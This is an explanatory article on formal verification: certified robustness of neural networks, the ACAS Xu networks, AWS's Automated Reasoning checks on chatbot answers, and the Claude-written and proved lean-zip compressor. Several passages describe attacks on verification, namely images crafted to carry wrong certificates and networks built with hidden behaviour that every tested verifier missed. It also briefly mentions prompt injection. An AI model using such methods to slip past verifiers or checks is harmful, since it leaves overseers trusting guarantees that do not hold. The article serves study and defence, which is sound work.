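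Real networks need far more splitting. In the type that Katz and colleagues studied, each internal node passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with *n* such nodes has up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and sometimes end with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

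### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at a given radius. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for a network whose training aimed at making it certifiable. It labels 85.37% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, after 1,000 seconds on each. Assuming that the network labelled all of those correctly, 100 typical test images divide as follows:

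| Images | What is known |
|---|---|
| 60 | The label is correct, and no change within the radius alters it. |
| 14 | The label is correct, but the verifier could not settle whether a change can alter it. |
| 11 | The label is correct, but some change within the radius alters it. |
| 15 | The label is wrong before anyone changes anything. |

Against the best possible attack within the radius, the network would classify between 60% and 75% of the images correctly, so 60% certified accuracy does not mean that an attacker can fool it on the other 40%.

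The certificates for the 60 images don't cover larger changes. If a cloud dims the scene and every colour value drops by 10, the change is five times the radius. If the camera tilts by a few degrees, a pixel on the edge between a dark roof and a bright sky may jump from 20 to 220. The network may still give the right label, but nobody has proved it. Researchers can verify a network against such changes if they first describe the changes mathematically. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movement, but its rotations are on the scale of 0.00025 degrees.

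A certificate also does not establish that a label is correct, because the definition compares *N*(*x*′) with *N*(*x*), not with the true label. If a network labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" and does the same for every image within the radius, it is robust at that photograph. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the testers know the correct labels, but a car on the road has no correct labels to check against.

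### Altered images that still carry certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this limit in an attack meant to make a certified system give a wrong label together with a certificate. They made smooth changes to photographs, such as lightening and darkening parts of them. The changes were much larger than the certified radius, but the photographs still looked natural. In one example, the system labelled a black swan as a "hook".

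One type of system they attacked adds random noise to many copies of an image and calculates a certified radius from how consistently it labels them. This radius measures the total change to the image, not the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural images at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On ImageNet, a collection of more detailed photographs, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level. At the two higher levels, the altered images had clearly smaller average radii (0.38 against 0.61 and 0.64 against 1.04), so at those levels a large radius was still some evidence that an image was unaltered.

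The other type uses range calculations like those in the cat and dog example. At radius 2/255, nine small networks on average gave 42% of natural CIFAR-10 images a correct label with a certificate, and gave 46% of the altered images a wrong label with a certificate. At 8/255, the figures were 28% and 33%. These percentages follow from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives about 15% for altered images at the smaller radius, which does not match the table.

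As Ghiasi and colleagues point out, the certificates were correct. The classifier gave the same label to every image within the radius of the altered swan, but the original swan was outside that radius. A user goes wrong by taking the certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns more generally that presenting certified systems as robust to adversarial examples can give users a false sense of security.

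### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Researchers can also verify properties that describe what a network should do. Katz and colleagues checked ten of these on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 internal nodes each. Every network takes five numbers that describe the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and the speed of its own aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

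Two of the properties, in words, are:

- If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right".

Katz and colleagues proved the first property for all 42 networks they tested it on, and the second for the one network they tested it on. The formal properties are narrower than their descriptions in words. The first covers only cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. At those speeds the gap closes by at least 1,900 feet per second, so the aircraft would meet in under a second if they were at the same height. The proof establishes that the network gives a warning, but not that the warning comes in time to turn.

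Together, the ten properties do not prove that the aircraft will not collide. They cover selected situations, and each concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advice, correct sensor readings and an aircraft that turns quickly enough, and the intruder may turn too. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, and left it to later work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

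Some of the ten properties turned out to be false. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures proved acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property had misstated what was needed. Another counterexample exposed a real fault, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to match. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and retraining was to correct it.

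### Floating-point arithmetic

Verifiers typically model a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the running system uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it down. The answer is 1 with 64 bits, or with 32 bits if the computer subtracts before it adds. Networks add up long lists of numbers, and different machines add them in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on each.

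Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such tiny differences can invalidate a verifier's results. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, and picked 32 certified images from each collection. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier, MIPVerify, would only just certify it. Then they searched within the radius for an image that the network labeled differently, using five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs, they found such an image even though MIPVerify had reported that none existed.

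Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, so 82 out of 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary certified images. CROWN, another verifier, is more cautious because it overestimates the ranges. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the borderline versions, though it also gave wrong results on a network built to mislead it. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary would not guarantee a fix, because the error has no known limit for an arbitrary network.

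Some verifiers do account for rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even these verifiers' guarantees hold only for the theoretical network. A verifier that correctly bounds the network's exact output may still miss what a particular machine computes. To demonstrate this, they built digit-recognition networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the machine's arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% with 32-bit.

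They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in a network sensitive to precision and in the hardest of three networks sensitive to the order of addition. The second result depends on a strict standard, because that network's hidden behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments where they ran it. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because users can rarely list every order in which a machine might add.

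The experiment is a warning for anyone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it. It does not show that honestly built networks lose their certified properties in use. Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete remedy, but they note that range calculations are reliable if the machine always adds in a known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to coarse numerical steps, so that rounding removes the differences between machines.

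### The networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, participants chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The problems in the 2026 competition included these:

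| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is correct in listed situations |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording does not change the category |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label is stable at radius 1/255 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label is stable under small changes |
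| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Image matches the requested distance |
| ImageNet photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Label is stable when one or more pixels change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Participants had voted on which problems to include, so the 94% does not indicate how often verification succeeds on networks in general. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

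Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and an unfinished first-time entry did so 955 times. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, which proof assistants already provide. The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an extreme borderline case can still depend on how the computer rounds numbers.

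The tools are further from verifying large AI systems than parameter counts imply. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary. The transformers are the networks most like language models, which use the same basic design, but contributors cut the transformers to two or three layers to make them verifiable. These small transformers label only about 60% of photographs correctly.

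In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that verification tools are far from being able to usefully handle even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters. A model with three billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest network in the competition, and frontier models are larger still. Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 research towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no such models.

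Size is one difficulty, but a verifier also needs a formal property to check, and nobody has a formula for a harmless answer. The sentence classifiers, which recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, show the limits of the present method. Separate software turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the classifier across a box in that 30-dimensional space that contains a set of rewordings. The proof does not cover that software or any rewording that falls outside the box.

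Researchers still have good reasons to want these narrow guarantees. Attackers have often broken defences based on rules of thumb, whereas a valid proof rules out every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet. The aerospace company Collins, which contributed networks that predict how long aircraft components will last, regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing regulators that a network has no unintended functions. The designers of the sentence classifiers suggest using small verified networks to screen inputs to larger, unverified systems. The FAR.AI talk, though sceptical, also supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio of safety methods.

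## Amazon's automated reasoning checks on chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a product that checks each of a language model's answers against a customer's own rules, such as a leave policy. It does not verify the model itself. AWS markets the product in terms of proof, as it had with earlier tools for a different kind of rule.

### "Provable security" for access policies

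A company that stores files with AWS writes access policies, which determine who may do what to which files. Andrew Gacek's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* describes an AWS tool called Zelkova that translates these policies into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of values makes a set of formulas true. To check whether an outsider can read the company's files, the solver looks for a read request from an outsider that the policy allows. If it shows there is none, the result covers every possible request.

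AWS calls this kind of work "provable security", which it explains on its security blog as proving that its systems "adhere to specific security properties". The claim covers only the properties named. Access policies suit this method because they are already formal. AWS's computers enforce them as written, so nobody has to interpret ordinary English before analysing them.

The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2019) described provable security less carefully, as assurance "that data is safe". An analysis of access policies cannot establish that, because an employee who is allowed to read a file can still leak it.

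### The claims for Automated Reasoning checks

In December 2024 AWS began to use solvers on text written by AI. It designed Automated Reasoning checks, part of the Bedrock Guardrails safeguards for applications built on large language models (LLMs), to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. AWS offered "a verifiable proof that a large language model (LLM) response is accurate" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), and added that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy".

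AWS made the product generally available in August 2025. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". In a blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS shortened the first claim to "up to 99% verification accuracy". By December, KINTO Technologies (2025), a customer, had changed "provable assurance" to "provable guarantees" on its engineering blog.

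The wording has changed little since. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) described validating outputs "with mathematical rigor" and repeated "up to 99% accuracy". The company's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, online in April 2026, promised "provably truthful responses".

AWS's technical documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* makes the narrower claim that customers can use the checks to steer a model towards content that is "provably consistent with your policy". An answer can be consistent with a policy and still be false, for example if the policy comes from an out-of-date staff handbook.

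### From a policy document to a verdict

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the product works. Most of them work at AWS. First, a language model reads the customer's policy document in pieces and writes its rules in a formal language. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

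Each variable has an English description of what it stands for. Software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. People can then review and correct the rules, but this step is optional.

When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three by default in the paper) separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' tenure asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver compares the translations, and each translation's confidence score is the share of models that support it. By default, all the models must agree.

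Finally, the solver checks the claim. Let *M* be the policy's rules, *P* the premises and *C* the claim. The solver looks for a case in which *M* and *P* are true and *C* is false. Here there is none, so the claim follows from the rules. There are seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* imply *C*, so the claim must be true. |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* imply not-*C*, so the claim must be false. |
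| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* leave open whether *C* is true. |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other. |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations do not agree enough. |
| No translations | The models could not express some or all of the text in the policy's variables. |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long or complicated to process. |

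Only the solver's work is proof. Language models translate the policy and the answer into logic, so both translations are statistical. The solver can prove that two translations are equivalent, but not that either has the same meaning as the English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a similar comparison, in which a model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. They describe agreement between the two formal versions as evidence of a faithful translation. Several models can also make the same mistake, as Mobileye's separate sensing systems can all miss the same car.

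AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the translation "may contain errors" and says the solver's result is correct if the translation is correct. The 2024 statement that the tools are not guessing is therefore true of the solver but not of the whole product. An AWS article in HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* says the checks turn responses into "formally verified, auditable artifacts", and the same limit applies to that claim.

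Mistakes in translating the policy can affect every later answer. Bayless and colleagues give an example from Ryanair's refund policy, which rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The model wrote the general rule without the exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger denied boarding that a refund was due, the check returned the verdict Impossible, because the general rule and the exception contradicted each other.

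Even a short English rule can have two logical readings. AWS's leave rule covers people with more than 12 months of service but doesn't exclude anyone else. If the chatbot tells someone with three months of service that they qualify, the verdict under this rule alone is Satisfiable. It would be Invalid only if the policy model also contained a rule that nobody else qualifies. People who read the English policy would probably assume this, but someone has to make sure the formal version includes it.

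### A leave question with a wrong translation

AWS gives "How long the employee has worked" as an example of a bad description of tenureMonths, because the models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months.

A full-time employee writes that she has been with the company for 18 weeks and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot wrongly says yes. The models translate her message as isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, recording the weeks as months. Since 18 is greater than 12, the rule applies and the verdict is Valid.

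The solver has correctly proved that a full-time employee with 18 months of service qualifies for leave, but this employee has only about four months. The same problem occurs with misformalization in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the wrong statement.

Using several models helps guard against this. If one of them converts 18 weeks into four months, the translations disagree and the default setting returns "Translation ambiguous". But if they all make the same mistake, the confidence score is 100%. The output includes the translation, so a person who checked it could notice the wrong number, but the product is meant to reduce how much people have to check.

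A translation can also be accurate but incomplete. AWS gives the example of a pupil who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the verdict may be Valid. AWS says the output would probably list the fake note as untranslated, and advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning.

### What the 99% counts

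AWS's announcement of August 2025 does not define the 99%. The company's researchers report one figure that fits, which they call soundness. In logic a sound checker never accepts a false claim, but they define soundness as a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers judged Valid ÷ all answers checked)

In a newer version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report a test with 563 questions and answers about policy documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a condition or reversing the claim, so "wrong" here includes incomplete answers. They checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Ten of these were wrong answers judged Valid, so soundness was 99.4%. In the November 2025 version, they reported 13 such errors in 1,566 decisions, a soundness of 99.2%.

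At exactly 99% soundness, 100 wrong answers would pass in every 10,000 answers checked. At the rates in the newer test, the number is about 60:

| Per 10,000 answers checked | Judged Valid | Not judged Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 5,700 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 3,240 |

The checks stopped more than 98% of the wrong answers but confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct ones (15%). The product's accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42%.

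If the advertised 99% is the soundness figure, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description, because a program that never approved anything would have 100% soundness without detecting any correct responses. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", and they report the 15% alongside it for this reason.

Someone who sees the verdict Valid may also want to know how often it is wrong, which in this test was 10 times out of 179, or 5.6%. An and colleagues chose soundness instead because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval.

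How often a Valid verdict is wrong depends partly on the chatbot. In the test, a third of the answers were wrong. If a chatbot got only 5% of answers wrong and the checks performed as they did in the test, 10,000 answers would include 500 wrong ones, of which about nine would pass. The checks would also confirm about 1,420 correct answers, so fewer than one Valid verdict in 100 would be wrong. Soundness would rise to 99.9% even though the checks had not improved.

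The test also compared Amazon's product with a simpler method, in which three language models judge each answer and all must approve it. The simpler method approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones, while Amazon's product approved 10 wrong answers and 169 correct ones. This means 7.6% of the simpler method's approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the product's. Much of the product's advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers.

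There seems to be no published independent test of the product. Amazon's researchers used their own extended version of a public set of questions. They have not released the extended version, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. They also note that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), which discusses the 2025 paper but does not test the product, points out that many cases fail verification without being definitely wrong.

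### Amazon's case for the product and its limits

Amazon's researchers argue that low coverage is acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection. If a chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for an interest-free loan, the company may face the consequences many times over. An answer not judged Valid can go to a member of staff, or back to the chatbot with an explanation of what is missing. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of such revision raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9% to 46%. However, the same checks judged the revised answers, so the increase does not establish how many of them were right.

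On its website for startups, AWS promises "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA". The software can check every answer, but if it fails to confirm most of the correct ones, the customer still needs a way to handle those.

Human review of the rules seems to help. In a small test with the Ryanair policy, the unreviewed rules let through 2 of 18 wrong answers and confirmed 11 of 44 correct ones. After several hours of corrections, none of the 18 passed and the checks confirmed 20 of the 44. But even if one wrong answer in ten still passed on average, there would be a 15% chance that none of the 18 would. The researchers had also used some of these tests while correcting the rules.

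A solver can also find cases that language models miss. In the paper's example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. Two Claude models accepted that answer, but Amazon's checks returned Satisfiable and gave a counterexample. Entry normally costs $35.75, after a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. Visitors can also buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, but using them cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the fee before tax to $38.125. The visitor can pay $9 for 15 credits and cover the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax.

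The counterexample depends on how the policy is read, which applies the tax to "the final expense". Amazon's version taxes the $32.125 the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the total would be about $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. A solver cannot determine which reading the park intended. Bayless and colleagues say that only people with authority over a policy can settle what it means, and give this as a reason to write the rules in a form those people can inspect.

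AWS lists other limits in its documentation. The checks work only in US English and cannot tell whether an answer is off-topic. They do not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a language model in its input. Policies with numerical tables or cross-references are hard to translate, according to An and colleagues, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The checks only return a verdict, so an answer judged Invalid still reaches the user unless the customer's own software stops it.

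## lean-zip, a compression program written and proved by AI

A language model wrote the whole lean-zip program and the proofs about it, whereas in Amazon's product language models translate text into logic and a solver does the proof. The proof assistant Lean checked lean-zip's proofs. Lean is also a programming language, so the program and its theorems can both be written in it, and no tool like hax has to translate between them.

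lean-zip reimplements zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, gave the job to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, with minimal guidance. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, announced the result in February 2026 in an essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests. Then came the theorems and their proofs. A faster version, with a proof that it was equivalent to the first, was still in progress. The project went on until at least late April, by which time it had taken about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 accepted sets of changes, according to CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, the slides of a talk.

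De Moura's essay claims that AI can "convert production software to a verified form today". The slides of his May talk, *Lean* (2026), say that the AI "proved the code correct". That code is the new Lean program. zlib, the widely used C library, has no such proof, and the project's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists recent fixes for buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.

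### What the main theorem guarantees

zlib compresses data with a method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. It could store "banana banana" as "banana", a space and an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The zlib format then adds a short header and a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage.

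The main theorem, with the function names shortened, was originally this:

for every *data* and *level* with size(*data*) < 1024 · 1024 · 1024,
decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = ok(*data*)

Its parts mean the following:

- *data* is any sequence of bytes.
- *level* sets how hard the program tries to shrink the data. zlib's levels run from 0 to 9, but the theorem covers every value from 0 to 255.
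- The condition on size limits the theorem to data of less than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gibibyte.
- *compress* and *decompress* are functions of lean-zip itself, not separate models of them.
- ok(*data*) is what the decompressor returns when it succeeds, so the theorem also rules out an error message in place of the data.

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of how Claude built the proof. The limit bounds the "fuel", a counter that goes down as a program runs so that Lean can verify that the program eventually stops. Claude picked a limit large enough to complete the proof. lean-zip may well have handled larger files correctly, but the theorem did not cover them.

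The theorem does not require any compression. If *compress* returns its input unchanged and *decompress* returns ok with whatever it receives, both sides of the equation are ok(*data*), so Lean would accept a proof for this useless program. Requiring the output always to be shorter than the input would make the theorem false for every program. There are 256 different one-byte files and the only shorter file is the empty one, so all 256 would have to compress to the empty file, and the decompressor could not recover the original.

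The round trip also does not establish that lean-zip follows the zlib format, a requirement that would rule out the copying program. If lean-zip's compressor and decompressor both calculated the checksum in the same wrong way, the round trip would still succeed, but every other program would reject the files. Proving conformity requires a mathematical definition of the format and a proof that the program agrees with it. Even a conforming program need not compress much, because DEFLATE allows a compressor to store blocks of data uncompressed.

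De Moura also reports proofs of the main theorem's round-trip property for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format. The project includes further proofs about the short codes and gzip's checksum. The additional round-trip proofs have the same limits as the main theorem, so lean-zip's success on zlib's tests is important evidence that it can exchange files with other programs, though only for the cases tested.

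A user also has to call the functions that the theorem is about. In about March 2026, the front page of *lean-zip*, hosted under Morrison's account name, kim-em, described the package as "Lean 4 bindings for zlib and Zstandard compression". Bindings let a Lean program call an existing C library. The page's examples used Zlib.compress, but the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress. Someone who copied the examples would apparently have run the old C code, which has no proof. Morrison later moved the code for Zstandard, a newer compression format, into a separate project, *lean-zstd*, which has its own specifications and proofs.

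As with VIPER, people still have to read the statement of the theorem, a task de Moura calls "the human job" in his slides. With lean-zip, they also have to find out what the names in the statement refer to.

### 106 million test runs

In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. The author removed the theorems, the documentation and the bindings to the C library, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The author did not want Claude to know that the code was verified, in case it gave up early.

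Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on the code that extracts ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives, the code that decompresses gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and the compressor. Claude also built versions of the program that report memory errors as they happen, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. In all, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, and four inputs made it crash.

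In these runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did find a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. They also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives.

This is an impressive record for a compression program, but it is mainly evidence about Lean as a programming language. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs that no one has proved theorems about, and Claude credited the type system in its own assessment.

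The experiment provides much less evidence about the round-trip theorem. The post does not describe comparing decompressed data with the original. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and few of the files that a fuzzer feeds to a decompressor are of that kind. The commenter akoboldfrying pointed out this limit of the theorem in a Hacker News discussion, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). People constantly decompress files from other programs, including some files from attackers.

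### The two bugs

Lean's runtime is written in C++ and has no proofs, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. When a program requested an array of bytes, the runtime added the length of a short header to the length of the array and reserved that much memory. If the requested length was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to a tiny number, as the message counter in hpke-rs wrapped around to zero. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes but let the program read far more data into them. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

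The other bug was in lean-zip itself. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed item. lean-zip's parser read this number and requested that much memory without first comparing the number with the actual file size. The ordinary *unzip* program does make this check. A very small archive that recorded an enormous item size could make lean-zip run out of memory and stop. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens other people's archives, which is called a denial of service. The missing check also let a malicious archive reach the overflow in the runtime.

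The post is inconsistent about whether the parser was verified. It first describes everything Claude received, including the code for ZIP and tar archives, as "purely the verified code". It later reports that the module containing the parser had no theorems even in the original project. The second description explains the result, which the post compares with a 2011 study of C compilers. In that study, random tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

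### The dispute over the headline

On Hacker News, several readers complained about the post's title. The commenter ctmnt objected that the author had found no error in the proven code, and that the overflow was in Lean's runtime, not in its kernel, the small component that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a separate flaw, found in the kernel in July. Lean had accepted a theorem about compression and decompression, and neither bug made that theorem false.

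The post's author replied in the discussion that the whole executable program is a fair target because users run all of it, and someone who loses money to an attacker is no better off if the fault was in the runtime. The author also pointed out that the archive parser was part of lean-zip itself.

Another commenter, crvdgc, asked what "this program" in the title refers to. If it means only the part with proofs, nobody found a bug in it, and if it also includes the parser and the runtime, Lean never proved it correct. The title is false either way, although the post states clearly that both bugs "sat outside the boundary of what the proofs cover".

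The reply applies better to the announcements than to the proof. De Moura's essay gives the theorem in full and explains its size limit, so a careful reader could see how much it covered. But no one could tell from the phrase "proved the code correct", which de Moura used in a talk several weeks after the post appeared, that the code for opening archives had no proof. Anyone deciding whether to open strangers' ZIP files with lean-zip would have needed to know that.

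Others made the claim stronger as they passed it on. The blog post summarised it as a guarantee that lean-zip was "entirely free of implementation bugs". Two days later, *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026), a set of podcast notes, repeated those words but added that both bugs were outside the verified code. The blog post also credited lean-zip to ten AI agents, a number that de Moura's slides give for a different project, a small programming language called Radix.

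### The repairs and the new theorem

The Lean developers fixed the runtime quickly. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, corrects the faulty calculation and adds overflow checks wherever the runtime reserves memory in a similar way. Lean released the same fix for the older version 4.28 that day. A request for an impossible amount of memory now produces an out-of-memory error instead of an overflow.

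That removes the more dangerous bug but does not fix the parser, which could still crash the program by trying to allocate too much memory. It is unclear whether Morrison's project has since added the missing check.

The theorem has changed too. De Moura's slides of 8 May still show the limit of one gibibyte, but a presentation on Lean's website in June has a version that lets the user choose the limit:

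for every *data*, *level* and *limit* with size(*data*) ≤ *limit*,
decompress(compress(*data*, *level*), *limit*) = ok(*data*)

This is a stronger result, because the theorem applies to data of any size, given a large enough limit. CC's slides show a similar theorem for raw DEFLATE but describe it as covering "every input under 1 GiB", which understates it.

A limit on output helps protect against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size when decompressed. The new theorem does not prove that lean-zip is safe from them, because it applies only when the original data fits within the limit. A decompressor that ignored the limit would still satisfy the theorem. The project's front page also warned that the functions for processing data piece by piece had no built-in limit, and that anyone using them on untrusted data should keep track of the output.

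Covering hostile files would require a theorem about what the decompressor does with any input, including damaged or malicious data. One possible theorem is that the decompressor always returns either an error or data within the limit, and never reserves more than a stated amount of memory. The parser would need its own theorem, since it handles the archive first.

AI agents have since helped to prove properties of this kind for existing C code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a library for another compression format. The theorems establish that these parts make no memory errors and that, if they finish, their results match a mathematical model. These guarantees cover only the listed components, and they hold only if the inputs meet stated requirements and the other functions the components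 call behave as assumed. Agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The work also exposed a case involving empty input where the C language does not define what the existing code should do.

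## AI-generated mathematics checked in Lean

A user of lean-zip has to check whether the program that runs is the one the theorem describes. This question does not arise in pure mathematics, where the theorem itself is the product. But the formal statement may still differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind, and Lean may have a flaw that makes it accept an invalid proof.

Both risks matter more now that AI writes proofs too long for anyone to read. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the week before 9 September 2026. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines, according to *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem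 that fits the margin*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits.

A reader can still check what those lines prove, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A formal statement about moving fluids needs many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. If *u* is the velocity of a fluid of constant density (taken as 1) and *p* is its pressure, then

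∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f* and div *u* = 0.

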